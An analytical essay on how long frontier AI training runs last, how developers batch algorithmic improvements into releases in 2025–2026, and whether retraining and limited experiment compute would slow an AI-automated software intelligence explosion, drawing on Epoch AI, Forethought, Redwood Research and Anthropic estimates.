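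That is close to the three or four months that the largest runs seem to take. It is shorter than Epoch AI's limit because rivals improve by spending more as well as by using better chips and methods. The match may be partly luck, since k is so uncertain. Halving k would give an answer of under two months, and doubling it would give more than seven. But the calculation shows how a developer could reach about the right length without predicting hardware, just by watching its own progress slow while competitors release new models.

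Practical problems also favor shorter runs. Developers can't be sure how fast chips and methods will improve, and a long run ties up money they may later want to spend on something better. Hardware failures also interrupt long runs. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 machines, training couldn't run for more than a day or two before a failure that engineers had to find and fix by hand.

### If algorithms improve faster

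Faster algorithmic progress reduces the maximum worthwhile length of a training run, but less than proportionally. If hardware keeps improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, the maximum is 12/(ln *a* + ln 1.35) months.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|
| 2× | 12.1 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 5.7 months |
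| 10× | 4.6 months |
| 20× | 3.6 months |
| 50× | 2.8 months |
| 4,096× (doubling every month) | 1.4 months |

Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, which would limit training runs to 4.6 months. His likely range gives a limit of about 3 to 12 months. If the tenfold figure is right, the largest runs may already be close to the limit, and developers would have little reason to lengthen them.

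Once algorithms improve much faster than hardware, a training run should last at most about 1.4 times as long as algorithmic efficiency takes to double. If automated research made efficiency double every month, a developer would want to finish its runs in about six weeks. On the same chips, such a run would use less than half the compute of a three-month run, but it could start later, with methods almost three times as efficient.

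Some recent data might suggest that progress has already sped up sharply. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

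Larger runs also reduce the loss, so algorithms may not be improving seven times faster. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once, together with much more compute. If so, the fast decline is partly due to research that had accumulated over those two years, and the rate of progress used in the formula may have changed much less.

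### When runs stop getting longer

Longer runs have allowed training compute to grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted a year. By these estimates, longer runs account for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, a little less than the third that Epoch AI gives. Over three years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 110 and the slower rate by about 33.

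Under the same analysis's assumed maximum of one year, the largest runs would reach the limit around 2029. If training times have been flat since 2023, the largest runs stopped getting longer well before then, and so far this has not slowed growth in compute much. Grok 3 trained for about five days less than GPT-4, which came out just under two years earlier, but used 17 times as much compute. That works out to more than fourfold growth a year, all of it from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. Grok 3 is a favorable example, since xAI had built an exceptionally large cluster, but it shows that a developer can use hardware to compensate for runs no longer getting longer.

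That can't go on indefinitely, because the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows only about 2.3-fold a year. If run lengths stay fixed and training compute continues to grow 4.8-fold, the largest run's share of that stock has to double every year. For a while, developers can get the extra chips by building clusters faster or connecting several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They can also divert chips from running experiments and serving customers.

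Larger computing clusters are likely to take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a cluster and having it ready. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, worth over $15 billion, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Longer lead times affect a developer's total stock of chips more directly than its largest training run, which can still grow faster than the stock if it uses a larger share of the chips. OpenAI could increase that share in 2026, since its run for GPT-6 used only a small part of its chips.

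The length of a training run also affects how much compute it can use. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months, and a given cluster can do 4.5 times as much computation in nine months as in two. Developers can make up for a shorter run by using more chips, but only up to a point, because the chips then have to exchange more data every second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, runs limited to three months become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present technology, because moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic.

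At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-6 would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. The limit is about 25 times higher, so training compute could grow 4.8-fold a year for roughly two more years before reaching it. After that, developers that want larger runs will have a reason to make them longer again, unless chips and networks improve enough to raise the limit.

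## Saving improvements for one large run or releasing them as they come

While a developer trains one model, its researchers keep finding ways to train the next one better. The developer can use each improvement as soon as it works, or it can hold several back and put them into one new training run, which is called batching. Batching requires fewer training runs, but customers wait longer and then get a bigger change at once.

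### How improvements reach a model

A new architecture usually requires a new pre-training run. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reportedly uses a looped transformer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses this design at length, which passes intermediate results through the same layers several times to do more computation without more parameters. Parameters learned for a single pass are unlikely to work well in a loop without a lot of retraining. A better mix of pre-training data also helps most if the model learns from it throughout the run.

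Improvements to post-training reach customers sooner, because the developer can apply them to a base model (the product of pre-training) that it already has. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI worked this way for a long time, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on base models from the era of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI has never confirmed this.

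Some improvements need no training. Faster inference software makes the same model cheaper to run, and a better search tool lets it find more information. A developer can also let a model use more compute on each question. In its GPT-5.5 safety report, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses extra compute in parallel. OpenAI still tested Pro separately in some areas because it judged that the setting could significantly change the risks.

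### Changing a model without starting again

Developers can sometimes change the data or the architecture without starting a new run. In continued training, they take a saved copy of a model and train it further with new data or methods. This works less well late in a run, because developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end, and raising it again can damage what the model has already learned.

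Distillation allows a larger change. A network with a new design first learns to imitate the old model and then trains further on its own. The new network can reach the old model's level with much less compute than the old model needed, but the developer must train it longer to get the full benefit of the new design.

OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2, is an unusually well-documented example of changing a model during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, called surgery. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries over ten months, about one every two weeks. Some followed changes to the network or the training process. Others let the system use more of the game's features or kept up with new versions of the game. OpenAI switched to one new version only eight days before the match against the world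 champions, when there was no time to retrain from scratch.

The aim of surgery is to build a new network that initially behaves exactly like the old one. If π is the old network, with parameters θ, and π′ is the new one, with parameters θ′, the team wanted

π′(o; θ′) = π(o; θ)

for every observation o. For example, if the new network takes an extra input, the team can set the connections from that input to zero. The input then has no effect at first, and the network learns to use it as training continues. When a change made an exact match impossible, the team settled for an approximate one.

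Surgery saved time but seems to have limited how good the system could become. Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch, took two months and about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 6.7 × 10²² for the original. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, whereas the original had plateaued at a lower skill level.

Berner and colleagues calculated that restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months, but acknowledged that they would then have made fewer changes. If they had instead batched the changes into five runs the size of Rerun, with about four new changes in each, the work would have taken ten months and 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as the real project. This comparison favors batching, since earlier designs might have learned more slowly. With surgery, the team also always had a strong player, so it could quickly see whether a new idea helped.

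They saw little need for surgery when developers understand a task well from the start. In language models, this applies better to pre-training, where the task of predicting text stays the same, than to post-training, where developers keep adding new kinds of tasks. This may be one reason developers often keep a base model for several releases and change the post-training.

### How large each jump is

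Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, and a developer releases a new model every T years using all the improvements it has found. If training compute stays the same, each model has G^T times the effective compute of the one before.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Release every month | Every three months | Every six months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× |
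| 10× | 1.2× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 50× | 1.4× | 2.7× | 7.1× | 50× |
| 4,096× (doubling every month) | 2× | 8× | 64× | 4,096× |

Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold per year. At that rate, a release every six months brings a 3.2-fold gain, and one every three months brings a 1.8-fold gain. If efficiency doubled every month, a release every three months would bring an 8-fold gain. By the 2025 estimates of Ho and colleagues, an 8-fold gain is worth about 0.35 units of capability, or between seven and eight months of progress at the frontier's pace that year.

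The time between releases doesn't affect the average rate of progress in this calculation. If efficiency improves tenfold per year, it rises 100-fold in two years whether the developer releases four models or twenty-four. But with a release every six months, just before each new model arrives, the best available one is missing improvements that would make it almost 3.2 times as efficient.

If training compute also grows 4.8-fold a year, the jump over six months is 6.9-fold instead of 3.2-fold. Updates between large runs make the jumps smaller. If half of the tenfold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, can reach customers without new pre-training, a new base model every six months adds only 1.8-fold when it is released.

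### A model of when to batch

In a simple model, a developer might choose the interval between training runs by weighing two costs. Each run has a fixed cost K. Holding improvements back also has a cost, because customers may choose a rival's better model. This second cost is c per year for each unit of backlog, where the backlog is the natural logarithm of the gain in effective compute that the developer has not yet released.

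If the logarithm of effective compute grows at rate g, the backlog is g × t at time t after a release. Over a whole interval T, the delay therefore costs c × g × T²/2. Adding the cost of the run and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

K/T + c × g × T/2

Long intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/(cg))

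Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. In log terms, the jump at each release is g × T, or √(2Kg/c).

Suppose a run costs $400 million, close to the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and a tenfold backlog costs the developer $3.2 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the best interval is six months and each release brings a 3.2-fold gain. If g quadruples, so that efficiency grows 10,000-fold a year, the interval falls to three months and the gain rises to tenfold, which is twice as large in log terms. Faster research therefore leads to more frequent releases with larger gains.

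The developer has a lot of room to depart from this schedule, because waiting twice or half as long as the formula recommends raises the average cost by only 25%. A rival's announcement or a delay in testing could easily matter more than that increase.

The formula also suggests why developers might release post-training updates much more often than new base models. If an update costs 1% as much as a new run, and customers value its improvements equally, the best interval between updates is a tenth of the best interval between runs.

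### When faster research does not bring larger jumps

Jumps grow in this model because K stays the same while research speeds up. If the cost of a run instead fell to a quarter when g quadrupled, the interval would shrink from six months to six weeks and each jump would still be 3.2-fold. If the cost fell further, the jumps would get smaller. A higher cost of delay, perhaps because of stronger competition, would also make releases smaller and more frequent.

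Better algorithms don't automatically make runs cheaper, since developers often use the savings to train a better model. But a developer can choose to make its runs shorter. Suppose it trains one model after another on the same chips, each run lasts a time L, and it fixes its methods at the start of each run. The methods in a model are L old when the model comes out and 2L old when the next one replaces it, so on average customers use methods that are 1.5L old. Apart from terms that don't depend on L, the average logarithm of effective compute is

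ln L − 1.5 × g × L

This is highest when L = 2/(3g). Each release then brings a gain of e^(2/3), or about 1.9-fold, however fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, each run lasts three and a half months, and if it doubles every month, 29 days.

Which calculation fits better depends on what makes a new model expensive. A developer can reduce chip time by stopping a run earlier, but preparing data, doing derisking runs and testing the finished model for safety take time and money even if the final run is short. Automated research might make some of this work cheaper too, and jumps would then grow less than the fixed-cost formula predicts.

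Batching also carries a risk that neither calculation includes. Changes that work well separately can interfere with each other, and a developer that introduces twenty at once may struggle to tell which one caused a problem. Many of Berner and colleagues' attempts at surgery failed, but each involved a limited set of changes, and the team could return to a working copy. A developer can reduce the risk by testing changes together in smaller runs, though this adds to the fixed cost.

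### Releases in 2025 and 2026

The release interval is the time between successive models that advance a developer's best capability. The list below covers the main models of this kind, including those that only selected customers could use at first. "New" means the model had a newly trained base.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | Unknown |
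| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 (limited) | Probably new |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Unknown |
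| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | New |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | Probably older |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Probably older |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | Probably older |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Probably older |
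| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Probably older |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | Probably older |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | New |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | New |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Unknown |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 5, 2025 | Unknown |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Unknown |
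| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | New |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (limited) | New |

The average interval was 69 days for Anthropic, 63 days for OpenAI and 150 days for Google. Google's figure may be too high because the list leaves out variants of Gemini 4 Argon and the smaller Flash models. Four Flash models came out between May and early September 2026, and some may have outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

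New base models came much less often. OpenAI went almost 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, then released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later. Google released Gemini 4 Argon a little over ten months after Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's pattern is harder to see because its version numbers don't show which models had a new base, though Mythos Preview probably did, since it was larger than the Opus series.

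At a tenfold yearly gain, releases 63 to 69 days apart each bring about a 1.5-fold improvement. OpenAI's 14 months without a new base model correspond to a 14-fold gain. Much of that gain reached customers earlier through post-training. If post-training delivered half of it on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5.5's new base model brought the remaining 3.8-fold gain at once. This assumes that OpenAI's pre-training research kept pace during those months, which nobody outside the company can check.

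OpenAI was still under competitive pressure after GPT-5. The Next Web reported that by December 2025 the company's staff were calling the situation a "Code Red" because Anthropic was winning business customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, 29 days after GPT-5.1. In the batching model, such pressure raises c and shortens the interval.

A single large run can also supply several releases. Google announced its new model on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and made it generally available two weeks later. In November, Google released three more models derived from it within eight days. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came out in the same week as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and cost 20% less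 per token. OpenAI had taken 75 days to make those improvements.

Release dates don't reliably show when a developer gains a new capability. Anthropic decided to use Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. It released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the general public in June. OpenAI postponed the release of Astra in August because of safety concerns, according to 华尔街见闻. Some of the time between releases therefore goes to testing and safeguards, and a shorter training run would not remove that time.

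### Whether periodic runs make progress smoother

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has argued that progress is probably smoother because developers test improvements at small scale first and carry out big training runs only periodically. He added that this can also make progress jumpier in some ways.

Releasing models less often makes a single discovery stand out less from other releases, but customers see a larger change on the day the model comes out. Suppose algorithms normally improve tenfold a year, and researchers also make one discovery that triples efficiency. With monthly releases, the model that includes the discovery brings a 3.6-fold gain, which is almost seven times the usual jump in log terms. With a release every six months, it brings a 9.5-fold gain, which is about twice the usual jump in log terms.

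Reasoning models support Greenblatt's view that even important discoveries tend to arrive gradually. He pointed out that OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023. The company released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the full model in December and o3 the following April. It could release useful early versions while it continued to improve the method, and it didn't need a new base model each time.

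Pre-training at OpenAI looks more like the jumpy case, if gw is right that two years of research reached its models all at once. Hardware can cause the same kind of delay. When new chips suit a different size or shape of model, the developer has a reason to start a new training run, and it will usually add all the algorithmic improvements it has saved.

GPT-6 Astra appears to be a gradual or a sudden improvement depending on the measure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). It scored only four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar logic puzzles, Raschka gives its score as 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose with general capability as steeply as scores on the original ARC-AGI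 do, an increase that large would require a gain of about 44 points on the index. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise far more steeply, or OpenAI made an advance specific to this kind of task that has little effect on a broad index.

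## Training time and experiments when AI systems do the research

Most of the estimates so far describe research by people. If AI systems could do all of that work, algorithms might improve much faster. But developers would still have to train new models to benefit from many of the improvements, and to test ideas on a limited number of chips. Researchers disagree about how much these two needs would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster on the same chips.

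### When progress would accelerate

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system does one paper's worth of research a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, which lets the same chips run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the number of copies only doubles. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued forever, that series adds up to 8 months, by which time the software in the example would be infinitely efficient. Real software must have some limit, but it could improve a great deal before reaching it.

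The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first twofold improvement in software takes a month. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, those doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even in the slower case, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

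"Software" here covers both how well AI systems think and how efficiently they run. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes r hard to measure, because nobody knows how many average researchers it takes to match a brilliant one.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4 for AI software. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, because past researchers had more compute every year and the AI systems doing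 the research would not.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
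| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. Most of the adjustments are informed guesses, and several are much larger than the gap between the median of 1.2 and the threshold of 1. The median is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold the true value is on.

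A different treatment of compute gives a much lower figure. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated research effort from OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff. The exponential growth rates were about 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff, and they gave compute about two thirds of the weight. With algorithmic efficiency growing at a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year, this gives

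r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

That return assumes that labor and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, only labor's one-third weight applies, and the return falls to about 0.3. With the same correction, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below 1, including the higher ones they based on counts of published papers.

Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for the lack of growth in compute. They argued that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that developers have not been able to run more of those over time anyway. If they had cut r by two thirds, their later adjustments would have taken it well below 1. The importance of compute for experiments is therefore one of the main points in dispute.

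Ho and Whitfill did not consider their figure reliable either. The calculation leaves out what OpenAI's researchers learn from work done elsewhere. Economists also designed the underlying growth model for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow a few percent a year. With unlimited researchers, the model predicts unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill recommended experiments, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

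### Six doublings instead of five

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how much retraining slows the acceleration if r is above 1. Let N be the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. In the simple model above, N = r/(r − 1), so an r of 1.25 gives an N of 5. Davidson's rough median for N was also 5, although he thought it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

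Suppose each cycle of progress consists of finding improvements and then training a new model. Doubling the overall pace means halving the time for both. After five doublings of software, the AI systems find improvements twice as fast, but the training run takes as long as before. The developer can halve the training time by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable one. The overall pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of software. In general, if it takes N doublings for the AI systems to find improvements twice as fast, it takes N + 1 to double the overall pace.

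If d is the time that software takes to double at the initial pace, the whole process takes roughly

d × N/ln 2

so raising N from 5 to 6 makes it 20% longer. After 30 doublings of software, the pace would be 32 times the original instead of 64 times, and a three-month training run would take less than three days. Retraining matters more in the most extreme scenarios. If software had to double only once before the pace doubled, retraining would raise this to two, and the process would take twice as long.

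Halving the length of training runs whenever the pace of progress doubles agrees with the earlier rule that the longest worthwhile run is 1/g, where g is the rate of progress. This may be hard to sustain, because sequential training steps and the testing of finished models don't speed up in proportion. But Davidson assumed that research stops while a model trains, and in practice researchers keep working, which reduces the delay from training.

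Davidson and Houlden later added the same change to a larger simulation. The simulation starts with 30 AI copies replacing each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, and assumes that they initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. It gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Including retraining barely changed the results, with the chance of three years' progress in one year at 57% with it and 56% without it.

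The effect is so small partly because N is usually large in this simulation. Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and compete for compute. With their median values, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%, and N starts at about 20, so one extra doubling makes a difference of 5%. In simulations where progress slows, the adjustment reverses, because the developer can lengthen its runs again and spend the efficiency gain on capability.

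### Starting with a 100-day run

Forethought's retraining note also contains a spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. In the model, a developer has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. It then uses half of that compute to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the same system. After 60 more days, better algorithms have made each new operation worth four of the original ones, but the first 100 days of training still account for most of the system's effective training compute. That total reaches 2.5 times its original level after 100 more days and 13 times after 200, and the system's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion.

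Davidson compared this with a version in which every improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months it takes for software in the model to become infinitely efficient. That limit isn't realistic, but it is useful for comparing the delays.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
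| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

When N is 3, a 100-day first run raises the time from 5 months to 16. Changing N from 3 to 4, as in Davidson's other analysis, would raise it from 5 months to only about 7.

The two analyses give such different answers mainly because they start from different situations. In the spreadsheet, software already doubles roughly every month, about ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote, yet the latest training run still took 100 days. In the other analysis, developers have shortened their runs as progress sped up. By the earlier calculation, a developer whose algorithms double in efficiency every month should train for at most about six weeks, so one that saw automation coming would be closer to the 30-day case. The 100-day case better fits a sudden change in which a single new model takes over research that people were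 doing the month before.

Another important assumption is that the version with retraining splits compute evenly between training and research. OpenAI seems to put only about a tenth of its compute into final training runs, although half is the best share in the simple model of bigger runs and better algorithms if doubling research compute doubles efficiency. In the version without retraining, all of the compute goes to research. Davidson nevertheless started both versions at the same pace, with software set to double in 35 days if research labor stayed the same. A real developer that moved half its compute from research to training would start more slowly than one that didn't need to retrain. The spreadsheet may therefore underestimate the delay from retraining, though a developer could also reduce that delay by dividing its compute better.

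The spreadsheet's assumptions are more favorable to fast progress in another way, because the developer keeps the benefit of its original training run. Ege Erdil, who doubts that a software intelligence explosion would get very far, made a version in which the developer has to train each new model from scratch. The note doesn't report Erdil's results, but the change clearly delays progress at the start, because the new model doesn't benefit from the first 10²⁹ FLOP and the AI researchers don't improve until a run finishes.

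With Davidson's starting figures and an N of 3, a new run using the original methods on half of the compute would take 200 days to match the original model. The developer could instead wait about 50 days for methods that are 2.5 times as efficient and then train for 80 days, but the new model would still take more than four months to match the old one. Discarding old training would matter less later, because the old operations would be worth far less than new ones.

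Both of Davidson's analyses leave out improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better tools, brief fine-tuning and faster inference software. If faster software doubles the speed at which AI systems think, they can do more research that same day. Davidson thought that if training runs took 100 days at the start, the process would probably take more than ten months unless these improvements were large.

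### Why more researchers may not help much

Even if training took no time, AI systems doing research would still need chips for experiments. A million of them could propose a huge number of ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test those ideas. As the easier ideas ran out, each further gain would probably take more experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, states the objection with a formula that economists use for factories. If C is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and both are 1 today, the speed of software progress relative to today is

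(½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can help. If C stays at 1, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ). The ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, about 6 when ρ is −0.4, and 32 when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(C × L), which has no ceiling, but quadrupling labor only doubles the speed.

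Epoch AI pointed out that one estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace without more chips. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between labor and compute in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from labor to compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Labor and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is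 below 1.

Their result depended on how they measured compute. Using the raw amount, they got an elasticity of 2.58, because companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell. They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

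If research labor can substitute for compute, a software intelligence explosion is possible when returns to research are high enough. If the two are complements, it would happen only if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu thought unlikely.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both lack yearly figures for research compute and instead assume that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio is based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI interpreted that spending very differently, concluding that most of the supposed training compute also went to experiments and unreleased models. The second estimate especially needed data on changes in the number of large experiments, but with a constant ratio that number never changes in the data.

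### What a fourfold gain in productivity is worth

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that technical staff, when surveyed, estimated the model made them about four times as productive (geometric mean) as they would be with no AI help. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because testing promising ideas still takes a lot of compute. It estimated that doubling the pace through higher staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

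The distinction had consequences, because one of Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capability is a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of automated research. Ryan Greenblatt thought that a true fourfold gain would bring the company much closer to that threshold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he proposed that the speed of algorithmic research is roughly

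labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labor measures how fast the staff work. With compute fixed, a fourfold gain makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributed two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI help for researchers doesn't speed up. Overall progress would then be

⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times as fast, and doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 5.3-fold.

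The two positions are easier to compare if we assume that overall progress grows as productivity raised to some power. Greenblatt's figures for a fourfold gain imply an exponent of about 0.4, since 4^0.4 is about 1.75. Anthropic's estimate that a 40-fold gain would double progress implies an exponent of about 0.19.

| Gain in productivity | Overall progress, Greenblatt's formula | Overall progress, exponent implied by Anthropic |
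|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.75× | 1.3× |
| 5.3× | 2× | 1.4× |
| 40× | 5.4× | 2× |

Greenblatt trusted his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so the last figure in its column is especially uncertain. He also considered an exponent of 0.3 for labor somewhat plausible. With that exponent, a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which matches the figure implied by Anthropic. Anthropic's estimate is therefore within Greenblatt's range of uncertainty, but at the pessimistic end. The company has not published the calculation behind it.

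Some of the gap may come from how staff understood the word "productivity". Greenblatt's formula requires a gain equivalent to every employee doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would be a smaller gain, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The gain would be smaller still if employees meant only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, since that work may have included minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic did not publish the wording of the question. If staff had one of the weaker meanings in mind, a low exponent could be reasonable for converting their answers.

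Greenblatt doubted that the gain was fourfold in the sense his formula needs, and guessed it was about 1.55-fold. Todd was also skeptical in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that such surveys are informal and attract the heaviest users of AI. In an earlier survey, the median Anthropic researcher reported a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup when they report on themselves. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though the tools have improved a great deal since then.

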